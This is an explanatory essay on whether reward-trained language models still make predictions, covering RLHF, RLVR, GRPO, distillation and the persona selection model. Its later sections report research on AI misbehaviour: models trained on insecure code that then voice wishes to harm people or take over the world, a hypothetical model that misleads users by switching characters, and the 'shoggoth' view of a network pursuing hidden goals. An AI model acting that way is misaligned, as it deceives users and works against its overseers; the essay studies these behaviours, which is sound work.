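# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and verifiable rewards: whether a language model's outputs are predictions

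## How language models are trained, and what "prediction" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first train the model to predict existing text from the web, books and code. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own text and a score, called the reward, determines which of that text becomes more likely in future and which becomes less likely. People who build and write about these models agree that the first stage produces a predictor, but they disagree on whether the word still fits after the second.

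Garrin McGoldrick illustrates the disagreement with two chess programs, in an essay that Downes (2026) reports. One program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play in a given position. The other chooses the move with the best chance of winning, having learned partly from its own games. Both output a next move. McGoldrick would call the first a next-move predictor but thinks the name "would be strange" for the second.

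Some chess programs predict human moves, and others play to win. Maia learned entirely from human games on Lichess, and *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that it predicts the exact human move up to 53 percent of the time. Versions of Leela and Stockfish, two engines that play to win, match the human move around 43 and 38 percent of the time, though nobody built them to do so. A few moves will therefore often not reveal which kind of program made them. The two kinds of program differ more clearly in positions where people make mistakes. At the 2024 Candidates tournament, Fabiano Caruana had a winning position against Ian Nepomniachtchi and blundered on move 59. *Oracle*, which presents another program for predicting human moves, reports that the program rated this blunder the likeliest move. In this hand-picked example,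 the blunder was the right output for a program predicting Caruana's move but would have been a bad one for a program playing to win.

The two kinds can also use the same network. Microsoft's *Maia* describes the chess engine as a reinforcement learning network, previously used to find the best move, that the developers retrained to predict what a person would do. Language models are trained in the opposite order, first to imitate people and then to achieve a high score.

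### From tokens to an assistant's answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about as long as a word or shorter. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to teaching slides from UT Austin. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, which opens a course on these training methods, uses the example prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The network converts the prompt into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. To use invented figures, "George" might get 0.80 and "a" 0.04, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest.

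The network computes only that list of probabilities. A separate, much simpler program then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating this process, called sampling, produces a whole answer. Later stages of training change the probabilities but not the procedure.

Next-token training initially sets those probabilities. Developers turn existing text into pairs, each with a run of text and the token that followed it, called the target token. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) gives the example of "The cat sat on the mat", which yields "The" followed by "cat", then "The cat" followed by "sat", and so on. For each pair, the network produces its probabilities, and the training procedure adjusts the network slightly to raise the target token's probability. Lambert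 says the training text amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, selected from a collection 10 to 20 times larger.

The result is a base model, which continues text. Lambert gives the prompt about 2006 to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The model correctly supplies "George W. Bush", then adds that the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush and that John McCain was a senator from Arizona. Some web page might well continue that way, but it is an odd reply to a person's question.

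Supervised fine-tuning addresses this oddness by training the model on example answers that people write or choose. For the 2006 prompt, the example might be a single sentence that names Bush and then ends. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* points out that the method is nearly the same as in pretraining. The measure of error is the same and each step still has a target token, but the model usually trains only on the answer and not on the prompt. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the later recipe standard, used about 10,000 such examples by Lambert's count. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million.

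Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses no target token. The model produces two or more responses to a prompt, such as "George W. Bush." and a fuller sentence with the dates of the presidency, and a person picks the best one. Lambert notes that another AI model now often does the picking. The developers use many such comparisons, around 100,000 for InstructGPT, to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any response. The difference between two responses' scores translates into a probability that a judge would prefer the first. This probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal, about 73 percent if the first is one point higher, and about 88 percent if it is two points higher.

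Once the reward model is ready, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody specifies which token should have come next at any point in a response. The objective also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had before this stage. Lambert explains that developers adopted this method because judging is easier than doing. Most people can tell which of two poems is better, even though few can write a masterpiece. The most likely continuation of a text is also not always the most useful one.

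Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result. For the 2006 prompt, the program could compare the final answer with a stored "George W. Bush" and give one point for a match and none otherwise. Real training problems are harder, typically mathematics with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. *The State Of LLMs 2025* described these as the two main fields at the time. The model may write pages of working before it answers, but under this simple check the working affects the reward only through the answer it leads to.

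Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, writes that RLVR became a major stage of training in 2025. Before then, the standard recipe was next-token training, then supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that models trained heavily with RLVR still use large amounts of RLHF, though Lambert sees computing effort shifting towards RLVR. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, in *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, credit the combination of next-token training and subsequent reinforcement learning with most of the recent advances in reasoning. An account of what a current model's outputs are therefore has to cover both kinds of training.

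Lambert also gives the reply of the finished Tülu 3 405B, which its developers built on the same Llama base. The reply is that George W. Bush was president in 2006 and served two terms, with the dates, and it ends there. The model had already gone through every training stage, so one cannot tell from the reply which stage did what. Tülu's preference stage was a variant that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning alone could plausibly have produced the same words. As with the chess programs, one cannot tell from the output alone whether the training rewarded matching a person or getting a result.

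### Three senses of "prediction"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word, which covers at least three things.

A prediction in the output sense is any probability assigned to what comes next, regardless of how it was produced or what it is for. A music player set to choose jazz for 70 percent of its songs makes predictions in this sense, because the setting assigns a probability to the next song being jazz.

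The scored sense is stricter, since it requires an output to be trained against an outcome that is fixed independently of it. A weather service predicts in this sense if it issues a chance of rain each evening, compares it with the rain gauge the next day and corrects its methods accordingly. The outcome is independent because the forecast does not affect whether it rains.

In the belief sense, a prediction is a belief or statement about what will happen. For example, a passenger who says the train will be late has made a prediction. A prediction in this sense doesn't require training, scoring or a number.

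Every model that outputs token probabilities makes predictions in the output sense, both before and after reinforcement learning, but this sense is very undemanding. If a chatbot gives "George" a probability of 0.80 and the software draws tokens in that proportion, "George" will follow in about 80 of 100 runs. Like the music player's setting, the figure cannot be mistaken, because it produces the result it describes. Accounts of how language models work often overlook this. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, for instance, describes the output as a probability for each word in the vocabulary, representing how likely that word is to be next in the sequence. This is exact for next-token training, where the sequence has a real next word, but when a chatbot is composing a reply, the only sequence is the one it is producing.

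The dispute therefore concerns the scored sense and the belief sense. A base model clearly predicts in the scored sense, since the target token was already in the training text. The same is true of supervised fine-tuning, except that somebody wrote or selected the text in order to shape the model. In RLHF and RLVR, the language model's tokens have no such outcome to match. The reward model in RLHF, however, is a predictor in the scored sense, because it trains against choices that judges have already made. Similarly, the chess program that plays to win makes a prediction when it estimates its chance of winning, and the game will bear that estimate out or not. McGoldrick's comparison suggests that the move it then plays is not a prediction.

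The belief sense raises a different difficulty, because it is unclear what the belief would be about. A model's token probabilities might amount to an expectation about how a text of this kind would continue, about how a judge would rate the response, or about nothing beyond the model's own next step. The statements a model writes can also be predictions in the belief sense, whatever probabilities its tokens had. A chatbot that writes "there is a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow" has made a prediction about tomorrow, even if the probability of the token "70" was 0.99.

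### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Two ideas from the study of forecasting make these distinctions testable. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which it announced a 70 percent chance of rain. The same check can be applied to a language model's token probabilities, using text that someone else wrote, or to the confidence it states in words, using the share of its answers that are right. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a service could announce a 30 percent chance every evening and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

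A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that the true probability gets the best expected score. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70 percent, and the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. The average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a hedge at 0.5, and 0.30 for a confident 1.0. This rule is proper because the honest forecast gets the lowest average penalty, whatever the true chance of rain is. If the score is instead the probability the forecaster placed on whatever happened, with higher scores being better, the honest 0.7 averages 0.58 and the overconfident 1.0 averages 0.70. That rule is improper, and a forecaster who learns from it will learn to exaggerate.

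Next-token training uses a proper scoring rule, the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target token. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies in the text, so this training pushes the model towards calibration. A reward for correct answers doesn't do this by itself, because it depends only on the answer, not the probability the model gave it. Suppose that on some type of question one answer is right 70 percent of the time and another is right the other 30 percent. A model that always gives the first answer averages 0.70 points per question, while one that gives the first 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent averages 0.58. These are the same figures as under the improper rule. The reward therefore encourages the model to put all its probability on the more likely answer. How far trained models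 actually do so has to be measured.

### The exchange between Harper and Piper

In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that no thinking goes into what language models write, only "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another" (quoted in the blog post *ai and the man behind the curtain*). Kelsey Piper replied in 2026, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, that this is false of models like ChatGPT. Piper grants that it describes base models, and installed one, the small GPT-2 from 2019, to show the difference. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880", and GPT-2 continued with a made-up president who resigned under fire and then entered Congress in 1887. When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 produced a rambling story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents, while a deployed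 assistant given the same request at least attempted the verse.

The demonstration proves less than it seems to. Piper admits that GPT-2 is a weak predictor, and Lambert's much larger base model did get its president right. More importantly, models learn to follow instructions largely through supervised fine-tuning, which is still next-token training with target tokens. An assistant that tries to write the verse could therefore be a predictor in the scored sense, trained on different text. Piper's other example, that a chatbot will produce very surprising text on request, has a similar weakness, because a good predictor would expect surprising text to follow such a request. The stronger argument against Harper concerns reinforcement learning, which favours accurate answers over inaccurate ones and answers that satisfy the user over answers that do not. Outputs are then no longer judged by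 how some existing text continued. Piper describes a chatbot as a machine that interprets text and identifies the response its creators will most approve of.

One reader of the column replied that Harper was right, that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that fine-tuning only "shifts the distribution of predictions". This is correct in the output sense, and Piper has no reason to deny it, but the scored sense requires an argument that a model is still fundamentally the predictor built by next-token training, even after reward training.

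That February, Scott Alexander objected to an assumption behind the slogan in an Astral Codex Ten post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Alexander argues that next-token prediction shaped the network much as evolution shaped human beings, and a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander adds that, on a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, and nobody concludes that people do not think. If that is right, Harper cannot conclude that a model does no thinking because it guesses the next word, even for a base model, where the description of the training is accurate.

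## What a training step learns from: a known next token or a reward

A language model's network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Raising one token's score therefore raises its probability and lowers the probabilities of all the others. Next-token training and reward training both adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the scores. The simplest way to compare them is to work out how each would change the scores at a single position in a text.

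### The two updates

Next-token training lowers the log loss, which means raising the logarithm of the target token's probability. That logarithm equals the target token's own score minus the logarithm of the total. Suppose the target token currently has a probability of 0.1. A small increase in its score raises the first part by the full amount and the second part by a tenth of it, so nine tenths remain as a gain. A small increase in any other token's score only raises the total, and the harm is proportional to that other token's probability. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) gives the general result, which for a whole vocabulary comes to:

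*push on the scores = target − p*

Here p is the list of the model's probabilities, and "target" is a list with 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token.

Reward training raises the average reward, which is the reward of each possible response times the probability that the model writes it, summed over all responses. There are far too many responses to add up. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the usual way round this. The model samples a response, and the training procedure works out which change would make that response more likely and multiplies the change by the reward. At each position the change has the same form as in next-token training, with the sampled token in the target's place. Developers usually subtract the reward they would expect in that situation, which leaves the advantage:

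*push on the scores = advantage × (sampled − p)*

The subtraction makes the pushes from individual samples vary less without changing their average. If every token earned the same reward, the pushes from different samples would cancel out, so only differences in reward have a lasting effect.

Consider a vocabulary of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Token | Probability | Push if the text continues with the third token | Push if the model samples the first token and its advantage is −0.5 |
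|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.15 |
| Third | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.05 |

The next-token push is (0, 0, 1) minus (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The reward push is −0.5 times the difference between (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If a step added these numbers directly to the scores, next-token training would change the probabilities to about 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31, and reward training to about 0.52, 0.37 and 0.11. Real steps are much smaller, and they change the scores indirectly, through weights that also affect every other text.

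The next-token push raises only the third token's score, and it is large because the model had given that token a low probability. The reward push reflects only that the first token led to a worse result than expected. The other two scores rise by 0.15 and 0.05, in the same 3-to-1 ratio as their probabilities, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that penalties work this way in general. The reward push doesn't indicate whether either of the other tokens would have been better, or which one.

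Penalties alone can improve a model. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split reward training into a part that reinforces correct responses and a part that penalises wrong ones, and ran each separately. With penalties only, and so without training on any correct responses, the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 94.0 percent at the first attempt on a test of competition mathematics, against 93.9 percent with a standard method that uses both parts. The model could already score 94.5 percent in its "thinking" mode, which the experiment had switched off, so the penalties probably brought out an ability it already had.

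Reward training also depends on what the model writes, because it can reinforce a token only after the model has sampled it. If a text contains a token that the model considered a one-in-a-million continuation, next-token training immediately and sharply raises that token's probability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this dependence on sampling by rewarding models for producing a particular line from a film. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the line about 3.5 percent of the time, learned it after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and never learned it. A reward that gave partial credit for near misses could teach even behaviour that a model almost never showed at the start, so the obstacle was the all-or-nothing reward.

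### One score for a whole response

In the three-token example, a single token had its own advantage. In practice, the model usually receives one score after it finishes the response, and the training procedure has to use that score to adjust the token probabilities at every position.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is now a standard choice for RLVR. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same question, 64 in the original paper. Each rollout's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how widely they vary.

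Suppose the model writes eight rollouts, and the two correct ones score 1 while the six wrong ones score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. With only one correct rollout in eight, the advantages would be about +2.65 and −0.38, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the model.

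GRPO gives every token in a rollout the advantage of the whole rollout, without marking individual tokens right or wrong. If a correct rollout contains 400 tokens, all 400 get an advantage of +1.73, including the commas and any slip the model later corrected. If a wrong rollout contains nine sound steps and then a mistake, the sound steps get the same advantage as the mistake, −0.58.

The method can work because good tokens tend to appear more often in good rollouts. Suppose four of the eight rollouts begin with "First", including both correct ones, and the other four begin with "Let". Leaving aside an adjustment for length, the advantages add up to about +2.3 for "First" and −2.3 for "Let", so the model will begin with "First" more often. If all eight had begun with "First", the advantages would have cancelled. The opening word may have had nothing to do with the result in this group, and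 it takes many groups to tell a useful choice from a lucky one. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO applies its update to every token of every rollout, but finds that only a small share of positions matters to the result.

Some methods evaluate smaller parts of a response. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind much early RLHF, trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward at each point in a response, so that neighbouring tokens can have different advantages. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately. These methods better indicate where a response went well or badly, but they still score only text that the model itself generated.

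### Where the ground truth lies

Reward training does use facts fixed independently of the model, which in RLVR are the answer keys and test suites. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the examples of a sum of prime numbers that must equal 77 and a Fibonacci program that must return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

Lambert, a member of the team that coined the term RLVR, recalls that the method was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". He considers that name slightly wrong. A mathematics problem may have a single correct answer to compare with, but many different programs pass the same tests, and many texts satisfy the same formatting instruction. A Fibonacci program that uses a loop would earn the same reward as one that calls itself, because the checker tests what the program does, and countless sequences of tokens can produce the same behavior.

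The closest thing to a target token in RLVR is the final answer to a mathematics problem. Once the model has written its working and only the result remains, the answer key determines that "77" is right. But there is no key for the working, and even for "77" the reward does not depend on how probable the model had made the answer.

In RLHF, the reward model trains on judges' choices between responses, and these choices are the ground truth. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that the new responses the language model then writes cannot add information about human preferences beyond those choices. By contrast, running a test suite on a new program produces a new fact about that program. Judges also often have no correct answer to compare responses against. In Lambert's example, a request to explain opportunity cost, a judge has to weigh clarity,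 completeness and helpfulness.

### What each kind of training favours

The two updates also converge to different probabilities. In the earlier example, answer A is right for 70 percent of the questions and answer B for the other 30 percent. Suppose the model cannot tell which questions are which, and currently gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3.

Under log loss, the score of A gets a push of +0.3 when A is the target and −0.7 when B is. A is the target 70 percent of the time, so the pushes average to zero and the model's probabilities stay the same. If the model moved to 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, its average loss would rise from 0.61 to 1.39, because the loss would be large whenever B was the target.

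A right-or-wrong reward moves the same model away from this point. Relative to the model's average reward of 0.58, answering A has an advantage of +0.12 and answering B has one of −0.28. When these advantages are weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the average push is about +0.08 on A's score and −0.08 on B's. The push continues to favour A until the model always answers A. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on training a small decision model, concludes that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability".

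This is an instance of a general theorem. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which there is always a best policy that involves no randomness. Random choices can help a learner discover which action is best, but they bring no benefit after that.

The contrast depends on the model's remaining uncertainty. If the model can learn the right answer to each question, both kinds of training lead it to give that answer with near certainty. The two also diverge when several answers are right. Suppose 90% of human programmers solve a task with a loop and the rest solve it without one. Log loss on their programs is lowest when the model uses a loop 90% of the time, whereas a test suite that accepts both versions gives the same reward for any mixture. Always answering A is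 the limit of reward training with no other influence. A KL penalty keeps the model from reaching that limit, and developers may stop training long before then.

### The objection that the updates have the same form

The policy gradient becomes the next-token update if the sampled token is replaced with one from existing text and the advantage is set to 1, so one might doubt whether the two formulas describe different kinds of learning. Shao and colleagues write supervised fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO as versions of a single formula that differ in the source of the text and the weight on each token. In supervised fine-tuning, people chose the text and the weight is always 1. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) likewise describes supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning on text the model didn't write, with a constant advantage of 1.

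*GFT* (2026) derives supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, with a suitable reweighting. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) derives the reward needed at a single position, which is zero for every wrong token and 1 divided by the model's probability for the true one. In the three-token example, the third token had a probability of 0.1, so sampling it would earn a reward of 10. The model would sample it one time in ten, so the average push would be exactly (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), the same as in next-token training.

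The mathematics is right, but it depends on dividing the reward by the model's probability for the token. With a plain reward of 1 for the true token, training reinforces an answer more often the more often the model already gives it, which is why the model in the 70/30 example drifts towards always answering A. Dividing by the probability cancels this effect exactly, and the best policy is then to answer A 70 percent of the time. Next-token training is therefore reinforcement learning, but its reward requires a known next token and varies with the model's own probability for that token, unlike the reward from an ordinary test suite or reward model.

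The comparison also works less well in the other direction, where reward training is described as weighted next-token training on the model's own rollouts. The model has just written the target tokens itself, and where the weight is negative, training makes them less likely. A prediction in the scored sense requires an outcome fixed independently of the output, and a token the model sampled is not such an outcome. The shared formula describes how the model's parameters change, which leaves open whether its outputs are predictions.

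### Training on the model's own successes

Rejection sampling, also called rejection fine-tuning, lies between the two methods. The model generates many rollouts, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model is then trained on the rest with ordinary next-token training. Every training step has a target token and a positive weight, as in supervised fine-tuning, but the model wrote the text and the checker selected it based on its result.

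The kind of optimum this leads to depends on how many correct answers the developers keep. Suppose the model cannot tell 100 questions apart, and A is right for 70 of them and B for the other 30. The model answers each question ten times, giving A seven times and B three times. If the developers keep every correct answer, they collect 490 examples of A and 90 of B, so A makes up 84 percent of the new training set. A second round raises that share to about 93 percent, and further rounds bring it closer to 100. If they instead keep one correct answer per question, the set contains 70 examples of A and 30 of B, and the model continues to give A 70 percent of the time.

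Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove more generally that with right-or-wrong rewards, the common algorithms all increase some function of the probability of a correct answer. The simplest policy gradient increases the probability itself. Sampling until each question has a fixed number of successes increases the logarithm of the probability, as training on log loss does. GRPO approximately increases the arcsine of the square root of the probability. In the 70/30 example, the arcsine function still favours always answering A, because it gives equal weight to questions with a 70 percent and a 30 percent chance of success, and A is right more often. Davis and Recht see no strong reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain probability. They add that increasing the logarithm amounts to ordinary likelihood training only if each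 question has a single correct answer.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that developers should maximize the logarithm of the success rate. The logarithm is steeper where success is rare, so raising the success rate by one percentage point counts ten times as much on a question the model solves 5 percent of the time as on one it solves 50 percent of the time. The proposed method divides by the number of correct rollouts, rather than by the number of all rollouts as the simplest policy gradient does, and it approaches likelihood training as the number of rollouts grows. The paper reports better results than GRPO on every model and task tested. RLVR with this objective could, in principle, train the probability of a final answer as a prediction of the answer key, although the reasoning that leads to the answer would still have no target.

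The results of fine-tuning on correct rollouts also depend on which version of the model produced them. Shao and colleagues compared training on correct rollouts from the original model with training on correct rollouts from the current model as it changed. The two methods did about equally well early on, but later training on the current model's rollouts did clearly better on both mathematics tests they used.

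### When RLHF and likelihood training coincide

Swamy and colleagues ask a similar question about human comparisons. Developers can skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using the logarithm of a response's probability as its score. The likelihood is then the probability of the judges' choices given those scores. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF would lead to the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of scores, the optimisation is perfect, and the objective includes a bonus for keeping responses varied. They prove a similar result with a KL penalty in place of the bonus.

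If two responses have rewards that differ by one point, the best policy without the bonus would always write the higher-scoring one. With a bonus of the right size, the best policy writes the higher-scoring response about 2.7 times as often as the other, or 73 percent of the time if it chooses only between these two. The usual formula for reward models also gives 73 percent as the probability that a judge would prefer that response. Under these conditions, the language model's probabilities match something outside the model, the estimated choices of judges, but this does not make them match how any existing text continued.

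The conditions do not hold well in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts with and without a reward model, using the same comparisons, starting point and optimisation method. In the version with a reward model, the language model wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new comparison to train on. This version consistently did better when GPT-4o judged the summaries, although it used no additional human data. After testing several explanations, Swamy and colleagues favour the idea that recognising a good summary is easier to learn than writing one. They found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as a large one, which supports this idea. They present it as the explanation with the least evidence against it, which seems fair given that the experiments covered one main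 task.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote, so each step has a target token. In a newer form, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own rollouts and the teacher assesses every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the simplest form to watching a chess grandmaster play, often in positions a novice will rarely reach, and the newer form to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves from "blunder" to "brilliant".

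The reward depends on how probable the sampled token is for the teacher and for the student. If the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the reward for sampling the first token is the logarithm of 0.2 / 0.6, or about −1.10. The reward would be about +0.85 for the second token and zero for the third. The update is the policy gradient, but it settles only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, which here are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. A method can therefore use sampled text and rewards and still train probabilities to match an outside standard.

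That standard, however, is another model's probabilities, and if the teacher has learned from rewards, the student is copying a policy. LMSYS (2026) describes training software that can use the teacher's signal alone, with the task reward set to zero, or combine it with rewards in the style of GRPO or PPO.

A training signal at every token may not identify the tokens that matter. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined a variant for writing code, where the teacher is the same model with access to extra feedback. In 45 to 71 percent of cases, the token where teacher and student differed most had nothing to do with the program's logic and belonged to something like a comment or documentation. That token was the main cause of the program's failure in only 1.1 to 8.9 percent of cases.

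## The view that a reward-trained model still predicts text

Reward training starts from a base model, which predicts text in the scored sense. On one view, the model still predicts text afterwards, and the reward changes only which text it predicts. One argument for this view is about what a network must learn to predict human writing. Another is a mathematical argument about the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

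### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) support this view by pointing out that predicting human writing, such as a story, a speech or a forum thread, requires some grasp of the people in it. All three work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. For example, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. He gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call a character that a model can simulate in this way a persona.

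A base model can already serve as a rough assistant if someone presents a request as part of a dialogue between a user and an assistant. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the request. The most likely continuation is then another helpful reply, and the model is still only predicting how the dialogue continues.

The persona selection model holds that a network still predicts what a character would say after later training, including reinforcement learning. This training refines the network's model of one character, the Assistant, including its knowledge, manners, preferences and aims. When a user asks Claude a question, the network predicts what the Assistant would say next. Marks and colleagues named the idea and collected the evidence for it, but they do not claim to have originated it, since several people had proposed it since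 2022.

On this view, the network produces replies the way it used to produce predictions, from an expectation about how a character would carry on. That is closer to prediction in the belief sense. Even if the view is right, the replies are not predictions in the scored sense, because no independent text can show that a reply was mispredicted. A base model that continues a speech by Barack Obama can be wrong because Obama gave real speeches, but the Assistant does not exist apart from the training that shapes it.

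### Evidence that training selects a character

According to the persona model, training a language model to give a particular response to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

Betley and colleagues trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then produced text expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. In a related experiment, a model trained to use outdated names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, as it was around 1880. The training examples did not mention world domination or the number of states. According to Marks and colleagues, the behaviours are connected because a person who does one is more likely to do the other.

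A technique called inoculation prompting supports this explanation. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious. The reinforced tokens are almost identical in both cases, so the difference would be hard to explain from those tokens alone. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

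A model can learn how a character behaves from statements about the character as well as from examples of its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no such answers.

These experiments trained models on fixed texts with target tokens, so they mainly show how a predictor generalises from new text and are weaker evidence about reward training. The persona explanation also came after most of the results. Careless programmers presumably write far more insecure code than malicious ones, so one could equally have expected an incompetent but friendly Assistant. Defenders can answer that the flaws in the training examples were unprompted and often blatant, and that the theory requires only that malicious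 characters become more likely than before, not that they become the most likely. The bird-name results are harder to dismiss, because few people other than nineteenth-century writers use those names.

Evidence from inside the networks bears more directly on finished assistants. Tools called sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to accompany a recognisable concept. Features found in a base model usually carry over to the model after later training. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had made broadly malicious. The feature that most strongly controlled the malice was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary training text. Lu and colleagues found a pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists in base models, where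 it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers that detect emotion from a network's internal activity worked as well on base models as on the versions trained to follow instructions.

Marks and colleagues note that the evidence from reused features may be biased, because those features may be the ones researchers find easiest to interpret. Finding shared features also doesn't establish what the network uses them for. A network like Maia's could use the same representation of a weak king to win at chess or to predict human moves.

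### Operating system or shoggoth

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On the "operating system" view, the network is like software that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside it. Any goal the system pursues is the Assistant's. In the strict form of this view, a reward-trained model is still purely a predictor, but training has changed how it models the person it is predicting.

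The opposite view is named after the shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction that people in the field often draw wearing a friendly mask. In this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet. The network could use the Assistant to pursue those goals, just as an actor could make Hamlet call for higher pay for actors.

The "router" picture falls between the two. In this picture, training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to simulate. Suppose developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate a character who lies. With a router, it might instead simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so neither character lies, but the user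 is still misled. Each sentence would be a fair prediction of what some character would say, but the choice of character would depend on what had earned reward.

Some observations fit the view that a reward-trained model still predicts text. Marks and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 with "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a dialogue. The model continued the text as though it came from a data file for a programming notebook, much as a base model might, rather than writing a poem.

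A coin-flip test gave a different result. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that offered a probability problem about dice if a coin landed heads and a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the user reported how the coin landed. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each side about 50 percent.

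The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may predict that stories in general turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may affect text by other speakers. Under any of these explanations, the model's probabilities no longer match how such a text would continue, even though the text is a user's message and not a reply. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against treating trained models as pure predictors, and they consider the idea that fine-tuning merely conditions a base model on new evidence "somewhat too strong".

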